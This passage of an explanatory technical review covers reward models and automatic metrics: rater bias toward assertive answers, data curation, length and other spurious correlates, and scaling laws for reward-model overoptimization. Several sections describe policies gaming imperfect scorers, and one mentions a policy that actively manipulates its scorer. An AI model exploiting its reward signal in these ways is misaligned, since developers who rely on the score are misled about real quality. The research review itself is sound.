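In the same study, Hosking and colleagues tested directly for a shared leaning. They asked five language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. A baseline version had no such instruction. Crowd workers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table gives the percentage of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

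| Instruction to the model | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The assertive texts were the most accurate by the crowd's count and the least accurate by the researchers' count. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The subset held only about 60 texts per version, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent comes down to a few texts. The researchers were also not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But the crowd found fewer than one in ten of the errors that the researchers' rate implies for assertive texts, and sample size alone can't explain so large a shortfall.

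Overall ratings can be biased in the same way. When Hosking and colleagues modeled the 1-to-5 quality scores as a weighted sum of error types, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors had much less weight. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68. Part of this correlation could arise because good answers also sound confident, and the study can't separate that from assertiveness raising the ratings. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but the models differed in many other ways, and the team calls this evidence preliminary.

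Asking raters about specific errors does not fully solve the problem. The researchers sometimes showed raters a response written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but no more likely to be false or to contradict itself. Raters still marked it down for both faults, probably because a bad first impression influenced their other answers.

### Whether curation or size improves preference data

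Developers of reward models have responded by checking and filtering their data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) probably describes the largest published effort, in which the team collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. People first checked labels with the help of search engines and language models. LLM judges then labeled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had verified. The team trained a reward model on these labels, tested it against the human ones, and looked for new data resembling the pairs it got wrong. After eight rounds they had about one million pairs. Reward models and LLM judges filtered the remaining millions without human involvement.

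The team tested the effects of dataset size and curation separately on an early version of the data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while performance kept rising as they added curated pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

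In a smaller experiment on the first round of curation, filtering by LLM judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The gain from human annotation depended on the guidance and tools annotators had. It was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had guidance on what a good answer to that prompt required, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. This fits the translation results, where careful checking also made a large difference.

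Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and put the pairs back into training, which raised the score of their best model from 85.8 to 88.6. The gain suggests that the discarded labels were wrong more often than right, at least by the standards of the benchmarks, because reversing random labels should not have helped.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, paid people to annotate 40,476 samples, with specialists for science, code and languages other than English. They also trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several data sets, so the data sets can be compared with the model held fixed. RM-Bench and JudgeBench both test whether a scorer can pick the correct answer from a pair.

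| Training data | Samples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Preference | about 80,000 | 73.6 | 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all parts | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| General, science and code parts only | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Multilingual part only | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |

The size of a data set predicts little about the results here. The largest set gave the worst results, and the smallest gave the best score on RM-Bench. Quadrupling the data from HelpSteer2 to the full HelpSteer3 added 1.2 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on the other. Wang and colleagues report gains of about ten points over the best earlier reward models, but the gain over the best earlier data set in the table is about five points. The rest comes from other changes, such as a newer base model. The five-point figure may also be somewhat high, because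 it uses the best part of HelpSteer3 for each benchmark, chosen separately.

Annotation instructions can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues told code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A model trained only on the code portion of the data then scored just 54.8 on JudgeBench's coding problems, which test only correctness. Although the annotators had followed their instructions, their labels did not measure the same thing as the benchmark.

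### When scorers label the data for other scorers

Gehrmann observes that researchers commonly use metrics to generate training data for reward models but pay little attention to which ones they use. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and Nectar, two preference data sets from 2023. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4's accuracy as a judge, 86.0 percent on the benchmark RewardBench, limits the quality of such data.

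If GPT-4's mistakes were random, a reward model trained on enough of its labels could average them out and become more accurate than GPT-4. But GPT-4 is known to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to answer like it, and more labels would teach the reward model that preference too.

The error becomes harder to detect when the same judge also helps to make the test. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 decided which answer counted as correct for some of RewardBench's harder chat prompts. A reward model that has copied GPT-4's mistakes can gain points for repeating them on these prompts, and a more accurate one can lose points. The loop can also be longer. People reward assertive answers, a reward model learns to do the same, a language model trained on its scores becomes more assertive, and developers use that language model to label the next data set. Each step is plausible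 given the evidence above, but none of these studies traced a single error through the whole loop.

Filtering can also keep a reward model's errors in its training data. In the automatic stage of Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared existing labels with the current reward model's preferences and could keep a pair without asking an LLM judge if the two agreed. This catches labels that conflict with what the reward model has learned, but a bad label stays if, for instance, the original labeler and the reward model both overrate bulleted lists. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified data, reduces this risk to the extent that those data don't share the same bias.

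More recently, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) added reasons to the labels in *R-Align*, which trains reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model rightly prefers the more sympathetic reply but cites that reply's bulleted list as the reason. This would be fully correct if judged by the preference label alone. So the team had Google's Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, and rewarded the reward model only if its choice matched the label and its reasons matched the explanation. On HelpSteer3 data, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way gave mismatched reasons for 29.2 percent of its correct choices, compared with 46.9 percent when trained on the choice alone.

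This extra information is useful, but it comes from one model. For data sets that had only labels, Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reason for whichever answer the label favored, so a wrong label could come with a persuasive argument. Gemini-3-Pro also judged whether other models' explanations matched its own, and it was one of the models tested. It had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons on all three benchmarks, at 1.6 to 5.6 percent, while the runner-up, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, had 3.4 to 11.7 percent. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini-3-Pro's judgments against those of human annotators, but its lead may still partly reflect agreement with itself.

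### Disagreement that is not error

The noise formula assumes that each pair has one true preference, which is often false. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in two preference data sets, starting from 100 examples of each. Raters differed over how long an answer should be, how to format it, and whether and how the model should refuse a request. On many creative requests, they differed in taste. Raters as a whole are known to favor longer answers, but individuals often disagreed about length, so the overall tendency describes some of them badly.

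Without knowing who gave which label, a developer cannot distinguish a large minority with a different preference from random labeling errors. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer a brief answer and 40 percent a detailed one, and people in each group choose the answer they prefer nine times out of ten. In the pooled data, the brief answer wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 percent, of comparisons. A single group that chooses the brief answer nine times out of ten would produce the same figure if 40 percent of its labels were reversed at random.

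A policy trained on these data can end up serving almost only the majority. The fitted gap is only 0.32, but with β at 0.1 the optimal policy would give the brief answer 96 percent of the time if both answers were equally likely before training. Two users in five would then nearly always get the answer they like less. More labels from the same population would not change this.

Cleaning the data can hide such a division before training begins. For HelpSteer3, three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if even these were more than two points apart. With ratings of −3, −2, −2, 3 and 3, this rule drops both 3s and records a clear preference for the first response. The team reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement that corrects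 for chance, where 1 is perfect), but calculated it after this filtering. The rule is reasonable when two raters got a factual question wrong, but when raters differ in taste, it removes evidence of a real disagreement.

MQM lets translators mark a purely subjective objection as neutral, which carries no penalty. This works because the source text gives translators a common standard for judging errors. Raters of general assistants often lack such a standard, and their values may differ as well as their tastes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about AI responses depend on the person and the context.

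Some researchers have therefore proposed reward models for individual users, or training objectives that account for separate groups. Both require data that preserve each rater's judgments, and group objectives also require a decision about how much weight to give each group's preferences. *Hidden Consensus* warns that even these methods can lose the variety they are meant to protect if they ultimately select one answer when several would be acceptable.

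## Scores that track surface features instead of quality

A scorer fitted to accurate human judgments can still rely on the wrong features. Good outputs often share an easily measured feature, such as their length or the amount of text they copy from a source. If a scorer relies on such a feature, its scores match human judgments only while the feature correlates with quality.

### When a correlation is spurious

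Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, give a formal definition. Let H(x, y) be the human score of output y for input x, F(x, y) the metric's score, and S(x, y) a measurable feature such as length. The feature is a *spurious correlate* if S correlates with H on the data that researchers use to evaluate the metric, but not on a carefully constructed test distribution. The metric is spuriously correlated with the feature if two conditions hold:

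1. F correlates highly with H on the evaluation data but not on the test distribution.
2. F still correlates with S on the test distribution.

Suppose the evaluation data for a chatbot metric consist of professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would agree closely with human raters. If all the replies were grammatical but half ignored the user's question, this agreement would disappear, because the checker would still measure only grammar.

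Whether a feature counts as spurious under this definition depends on the test distribution someone chooses. A feature such as length can be spurious for one set of outputs and informative for another, which is why researchers disagree about such features.

### Metrics that follow copying, length and fluency

Durmus and colleagues studied two metrics of whether a summary is faithful, meaning that it contains only what the article supports. FactCC was trained on synthetic examples made by altering sentences from articles, and DAE was trained on human labels for single words and the grammatical links between them. Neither metric needs a reference summary.

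The team compared both with *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. A summary made of copied sentences is usually faithful, so density gives some information about faithfulness. But it can't separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies equally long passages.

For 16 summarization systems, FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC did.

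Noise in human scores lowers every metric's correlation with them, so a higher correlation with density does not by itself prove reliance on density. But noise is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If DAE and density were related only through true faithfulness, a correlation of 0.76 between them would mean that the human scores correlated at only about 0.44 with true faithfulness.

Durmus and colleagues then checked how often each score ranked two systems in the same order as people did. They did this for all pairs of systems and for pairs within a group they call abstractive and faithful. Systems in this group mostly use their own words (density below 30) and have human faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5. The best systems of the time were in this group, so developers most needed to compare them. *Coverage* is the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the article.

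| Score | All pairs ordered correctly (%) | Abstractive, faithful pairs ordered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5 | 26.6 |
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |

Across all pairs, neither learned metric did better than density. Within the group, all four scores did worse than chance. Durmus and colleagues attribute the drop to the systems' similar densities, which make it hard for density to distinguish between them. That would account for a fall to about 50 percent but not below it. People may have given slightly lower ratings to the systems in this group that copied more, or the group may have been so small that chance played a part. The result clearly meets the first condition of the definition. The evidence for the second is less direct, because the team reports the metrics' correlation with density only for the full set of summaries.

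Metrics for dialogue had similar problems. Here the simple features were the length of a reply and its *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Neither takes account of what the user said. On one of three data sets, TopicalChat, a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings significantly better than any learned metric. Scores from USL-H, the most consistent learned metric, correlated positively with length on PersonaChat (0.51) and TopicalChat (0.36) but negatively on DailyDialog (−0.21), so the direction of the effect on one data set could not be assumed to hold on another.

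Some researchers use perplexity to measure fluency, treating lower values as better. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the language model GPT-2 on passages from well-edited Wikipedia articles. Repeating the last ten tokens of a passage lowered its perplexity in about 98 percent of cases, although the repetition added nothing. Removing the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. A few extreme passages strongly affect these averages, but not the 98 percent figure.

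### How much of a reward gain is length

Reward models have a similar problem with length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three preference data sets to train reward models and policies based on Llama-7B. WebGPT has human labels on answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by user votes, and RLCD has synthetic dialogues in which one response in each pair comes from a prompt that asks for an unhelpful answer.

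To measure the role of length, the team sorted outputs by length into 20-token ranges and compared rewards within each range before and after reinforcement learning. If training raises the average reward by 1 point but outputs of equal length gain only 0.2 points, then 80 percent of the gain comes from longer outputs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
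| Share of reward gain independent of length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward and length for the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Length thus accounts for 98 percent of the reward gain on WebGPT, 47 percent on Stack and 73 percent on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is the least certain, because outputs grew so much longer that few outputs from before and after training fell into the same length group. With a stronger KL penalty, outputs stayed closer to their original length, and length still accounted for 85 percent of the gain. The Stack figure may be lower partly because outputs had nearly reached the length limit before training.

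These percentages describe the reward, not the quality of the answers. Even if a longer answer contains more useful information, the calculation would still attribute its higher reward to length.

Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a rule that gave the highest reward to outputs of a chosen target length. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred the outputs of the policy trained on length to those of the original model in 56 percent of cases on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for the policy trained on the learned reward model.

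The simulated annotators may also favor long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Drawing eight outputs from the original model and keeping the longest gave win rates of only 48, 57 and 52 percent, even though the outputs on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those of the policy trained on length. The team suggests that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptively to produce longer answers. Without the penalty, training on length gave win rates of 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD. Judged by these annotators, then, the learned reward models added little to a simple length rule, though training on that rule did more than lengthen the text.

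The correlations in the table are high even though the data only slightly favors longer responses. Singhal and colleagues followed the score gap of each training pair over several rounds of training. The gap stayed close to zero for most pairs, so the reward models learned little from them. People had mostly preferred the longer response in pairs with large correct gaps, and had usually preferred the shorter one when a reward model was confidently wrong. Length is easy to learn, and a small set of easy pairs seems to have had a large influence on the models.

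Newer reward models still tend to give longer responses higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations between length and reward for two 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama, and found 0.369 for AllenAI's model and 0.267 for Skywork's. These figures come from RewardBench 2 and use a different kind of correlation, so they don't show that length matters less than it did in 2023. Such a correlation isn't always an error, because the longer responses in a benchmark may be correct more often.

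Whether length raises or lowers a score depends on the task. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models for mathematics gave clearly lower rewards to longer solutions. Scoring against rubrics does not avoid length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which 90.2 percent of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, but there was no such link for criteria that require something to be absent.

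Reward models can also respond to other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and pieces of bold text, and the share of a response's words that also occur in the prompt. This overlap with the prompt resembles the copying that distorted the faithfulness metrics' scores.

### Testing a feature by changing it

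A correlation can't show which feature a scorer responds to, because features often occur together. Long answers, for example, also tend to have more lists and technical terms. A *counterfactual pair* isolates a feature by using two responses to the same prompt that, ideally, differ only in that feature. If the scorer consistently rates the response with more of the feature higher, the feature itself affects the score.

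A language model used to alter one feature of a response may also fix grammar or change the tone. To account for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites rather than using the original, so that both texts would include the model's incidental changes.

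The five features tested were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, people also judged 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the scorer's preference differs from the human majority's.

Four of the scorers were reward models trained on Skywork preference data. Two were based on Gemma 2 (2 and 27 billion parameters), one on Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and one on Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Three other scorers were LLM judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

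The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of pairs on average. The rate was above 50 percent, worse than guessing, for jargon and vagueness, but only 12.6 percent for lists. The scorers preferred the list version in 89.5 percent of pairs, but the reward models' preference for lists was no stronger than people's. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not in itself evidence of a fault. LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people. The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did.

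Two details of the method make the miscalibration figures hard to interpret precisely. For most kinds of pairs, raters could choose a tie, and the formula as written counts the scorer as wrong whenever it prefers the altered version in a tied pair. The rewrites also changed more than the intended feature. In the team's example of verbosity, the short answer states that regular exercise improves heart health and reduces stress. The long one adds that jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day may have these effects, which a reader could find useful.

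Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the preferences to the training data. When only one response in a training pair used jargon, people chose that response 54.4 percent of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5 percent of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and 0.36 with the choices of a reward model. The team concludes that reward models can turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences.

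Part of that strength comes from counting only which response wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice rate of 54.4 percent corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.18 points. A reward model that had learned exactly this gap would score the jargon version higher in every pair of otherwise equal answers, so its skew would be 100 percent. Optimization would still magnify this small gap. With β at 0.1, the jargon version would end up 5.8 times as likely as an answer that was equally likely at the start.

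Swapping the order of two answers is a cleaner test of whether scores depend on surface features, because it leaves the text of both answers unchanged. An LLM judge that reads both at once may score one position higher, while a reward model that scores each answer separately can't. Running the judge once in each order and averaging the results removes a constant bonus for one position but doubles the number of judge calls.

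Gehrmann lists sensitivity to answer order among the known problems of scorers, along with preferences for confident answers and for style over content, but gives no effect sizes. The MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to ignore order and length, but such instructions may have little effect, since Gehrmann also cites two studies in which the amount of detail in a judge's prompt had little influence on its performance.

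### Whether the score depends on the question

Researchers can also remove or change the input and keep the output the same. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics reward models trained to predict whether a solution is correct. They ran best-of-n selection, giving the reward model the right question, no question, or a question from another problem. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks. Outcome models score a whole solution. Process models, which include the Skywork models, score each step, and the team used the score for the last step.

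| Reward model | n | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork-o1, 7 billion | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 outcome model, 8 billion | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 process model, 8 billion | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the question made almost no difference for the Skywork models. With the Llama outcome model, selection still gave a 7.4-point improvement without the question, compared with 10.4 points with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models measure whether a solution is consistent with itself and with the question, not whether its reasoning solves the problem.

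The evidence supports only part of this conclusion. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and conditions, so removing the question still leaves much of its information available. Supplying the wrong question also lowered results much more than removing the question did, so these models do use the question when they have one. Replacing the numbers in a question with random ones changed the scores more than the other tests of the question did. A good scorer should react this way, because a correct solution to the original problem is usually wrong for the altered one.

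Under Durmus and colleagues' definition, consistency is the feature and correctness is the quality. Proving that the link between them is spurious would require a set of problems whose wrong solutions are as consistent as the right ones. Xu and colleagues did not build such a set, but their results show that a reward model can rank solutions well with little information from the question.

### Taking a feature out of the score

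Durmus and colleagues tried to stop their own metric from using density with a method called *gradient reversal*. A pretrained language model, the encoder, turns an article and its summary into an internal representation. One output layer predicts from it whether the summary is faithful, and a second predicts the summary's density. The second layer learns in the normal way and becomes better at predicting density. But before its gradient reaches the encoder, the training procedure reverses the sign, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes density harder to predict. The encoder's weights follow the gradient of

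faithfulness loss − λ × density loss,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The encoder therefore has to keep what helps with faithfulness while losing what reveals density.

The new metric's correlation with density was 0.28. It ordered 85.3 percent of all system pairs correctly and 59.2 percent of the pairs in the abstractive, faithful group. The same model without the density layer ordered 77.9 and 27.7 percent correctly, so the improvement did not come from a better encoder. Still, 59.2 percent is not far above chance, and all the results come from one data set.

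*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality in a reward model. The model has two output layers on the same representation, one for a quality score Q and one for a length score L. Their sum takes the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss, so together they have to explain the human choices. A second loss divides the work between them:

|ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length),

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. After training, developers discard the length score and give the policy only the quality score.

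LLM judges also tend to favor long answers, so the ODIN paper compared policies whose outputs had the same average length. At equal length, policies trained with ODIN had higher win rates than those trained on an ordinary reward model. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token also helped, but less, and the paper tested this penalty in fewer experiments.

Gradient reversal tries to erase density from the representation, whereas ODIN leaves length there and restricts only the quality score. That restriction is fairly loose, because the score could reward length on some prompts and penalize it on others while the overall correlation stayed at zero. But the ODIN team ran a stronger test. They optimized policies against the score, which rewards the policies for exploiting any remaining weaknesses, while Durmus and colleagues only ranked existing systems, none of which had trained on their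 metric. Both methods require developers to know in advance which feature to remove and how to measure it.

Changing the training data is another option. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The models had not favored lists or sycophancy more than people did, so the new pairs made them penalize these features too much. Because the feature appears only in the rejected responses, a reward model can learn that it is bad in itself.

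Singhal and colleagues added pairs to the reward model's training data in which the rejected response to a prompt counts as better than a good response to some other prompt. These pairs don't target length directly, but a reward model has to take account of the prompt to order them correctly. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. The effect on policies was less consistent. Simulated annotators preferred the policy trained with the new reward model to the standard one in 58 percent of cases on Stack, 49 percent on WebGPT and 44 percent on RLCD.

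### When length is part of quality

Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal, because a longer answer may be more informative. Suppose one answer gives all five steps of a repair in 200 tokens and another gives only the first three in 120. If ODIN's length score accounts for the difference between them, both answers can get the same quality score. Discarding the length score then also removes the reason to prefer the complete answer.

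Experiments with balanced data show how hard it is to tell whether a scorer has lost a bias or useful information. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. Accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent on WebGPT, from 70 to 61.9 on Stack and from 80 to 73.1 on RLCD. Accuracy should fall somewhat even if length has no bearing on quality, because the full data sets favor longer responses and a scorer that ignores length can't use that pattern to predict which response won.

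The policies give a better indication, though only on two data sets. On Stack, the policy trained on the balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and simulated annotators preferred it to the standard policy in 57 percent of cases, so its reward model's lower accuracy evidently did no harm. On RLCD, the balanced-data policy won only 44 percent of comparisons, and its reward model's correlation with length had fallen only from 0.67 to 0.62.

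A 2025 study by Bu and colleagues, described in *Reward Bias Substitution*, supports the objection more directly. They tested length balancing and separating length into a second output, as in ODIN. Both methods reduced the correlation with length but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where length matters and annotators favored the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. A single correction for all prompts treats a request for a detailed explanation like a request for a one-line answer.

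Corrections can also fail on data unlike the data used to develop them. *One Bias After Another* tried to correct for length with a probe, which reads a feature from a model's internal state. On RewardBench 2, which differed from the data used to build the probe, the correlation between the AllenAI model's scores and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after the correction.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that even a successful correction for length may lead a policy to exploit another feature, because reward models rely on several surface features at once. It names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes. Developers who correct for length should therefore measure both before and after the change, since a shorter answer is not an improvement if it is more sycophantic or overconfident.

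## What happens when a system is optimized against an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling, MBR decoding and reinforcement learning all favor outputs with high scores. An output may score high because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. The more outputs a system searches, the more chances it has to find an overrated one. A scorer that is accurate on ordinary outputs can therefore badly overrate the one it ranks first.

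### Why selection also picks errors

Suppose that a score is the true quality of a response plus an independent random error, and that both follow normal distributions centered on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average quality of responses with a particular score:

average quality = score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error)),

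where V is the variance. If both variances are 1, quality is on average half the score. The best-scoring of 10 responses then has an expected score of about 2.18 and an expected quality of 1.09. With 100 responses, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. The other half of each score is error, and it grows just as fast as the quality does.

Random error in the score wastes part of the selection effort, but quality still rises with more selection. Gao and colleagues observed that quality eventually fell, which random error alone cannot explain.

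Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer outputs higher keeps rewarding extra text even when it no longer helps. The error then depends on what the optimizer does, because it grows in the direction the optimizer is moving. They also describe a case in which a policy actively manipulates its scorer, but they consider their models too weak for that and warn that more capable ones might not follow their results.

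### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring this process requires far more quality judgments than a team can afford to buy from people, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They treated its score, the *gold score*, as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and recorded the gold score throughout.

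They express the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. If the gold score starts at zero, it follows

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

gold score = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α determines how much quality improves in the first steps, and β determines how quickly the gains turn into losses. The second formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of responses.

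An illustrative case, with values that do not come from the experiments, has α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 1.67, or about 43 responses. Searching through four responses provides almost three quarters of the peak gain, while searching through 60,000 loses most of it. Halving β to 0.15 would double the peak gain to 1.67 and move the peak to about 180,000 responses.

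A developer who sees only the reward model's score cannot tell when the gold score has peaked. In the experiments, the reward model's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d while the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as reward models grew, so optimization against larger models could go further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score, but training on the same data four times instead of once did not.

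A larger policy did not over-optimize sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment included only these two sizes.

The values of d for the two methods are not comparable because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal reward-model scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

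The gold score in all these experiments came from a model, so the curves are probably too optimistic, and true quality could peak earlier than the gold score. The small reward models shared the gold model's architecture and learned from its labels. If they also shared some of its errors, a policy that exploited those errors would raise both scores. The gold model had learned from human raters, so it may have inherited biases such as the preference for assertive answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture this gap between what raters choose and what people want.

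### What later work confirmed and revised

Some training methods do without a separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in these methods too. It measured quality by GPT-4's choices between outputs. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

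A quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, has the same shape as the best-of-n formula and fit about as well as the logarithmic version. The results support a rise and fall that depends on d, but they give little reason to prefer the logarithmic version. In the same work, correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimization and might even have made it worse. Smaller models, and models allowed less KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length.

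Gao and colleagues had found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no policy can gain more than

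σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt.

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many random draws is only a limited distance above the average. K limits how strongly the policy can favor the best responses. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of usable data, moving further from the original policy brings no more improvement, so K should grow with the logarithm of M.

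The rule implies that even a modest increase in the gain requires much more data. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41 percent.

The formula gives an upper limit but does not predict that true reward will fall. To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take as their proxy the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. A policy's average true reward then always equals its average proxy reward, so further optimization never lowers true reward. In this setting, true reward can decline only if the reward model falls short of the best estimate, for instance because it is overconfident about responses unlike those in its training data.

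They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, ln M 99.0 percent, √M 80.3 percent, and M 57.1 percent. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M). For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better with noise-free labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

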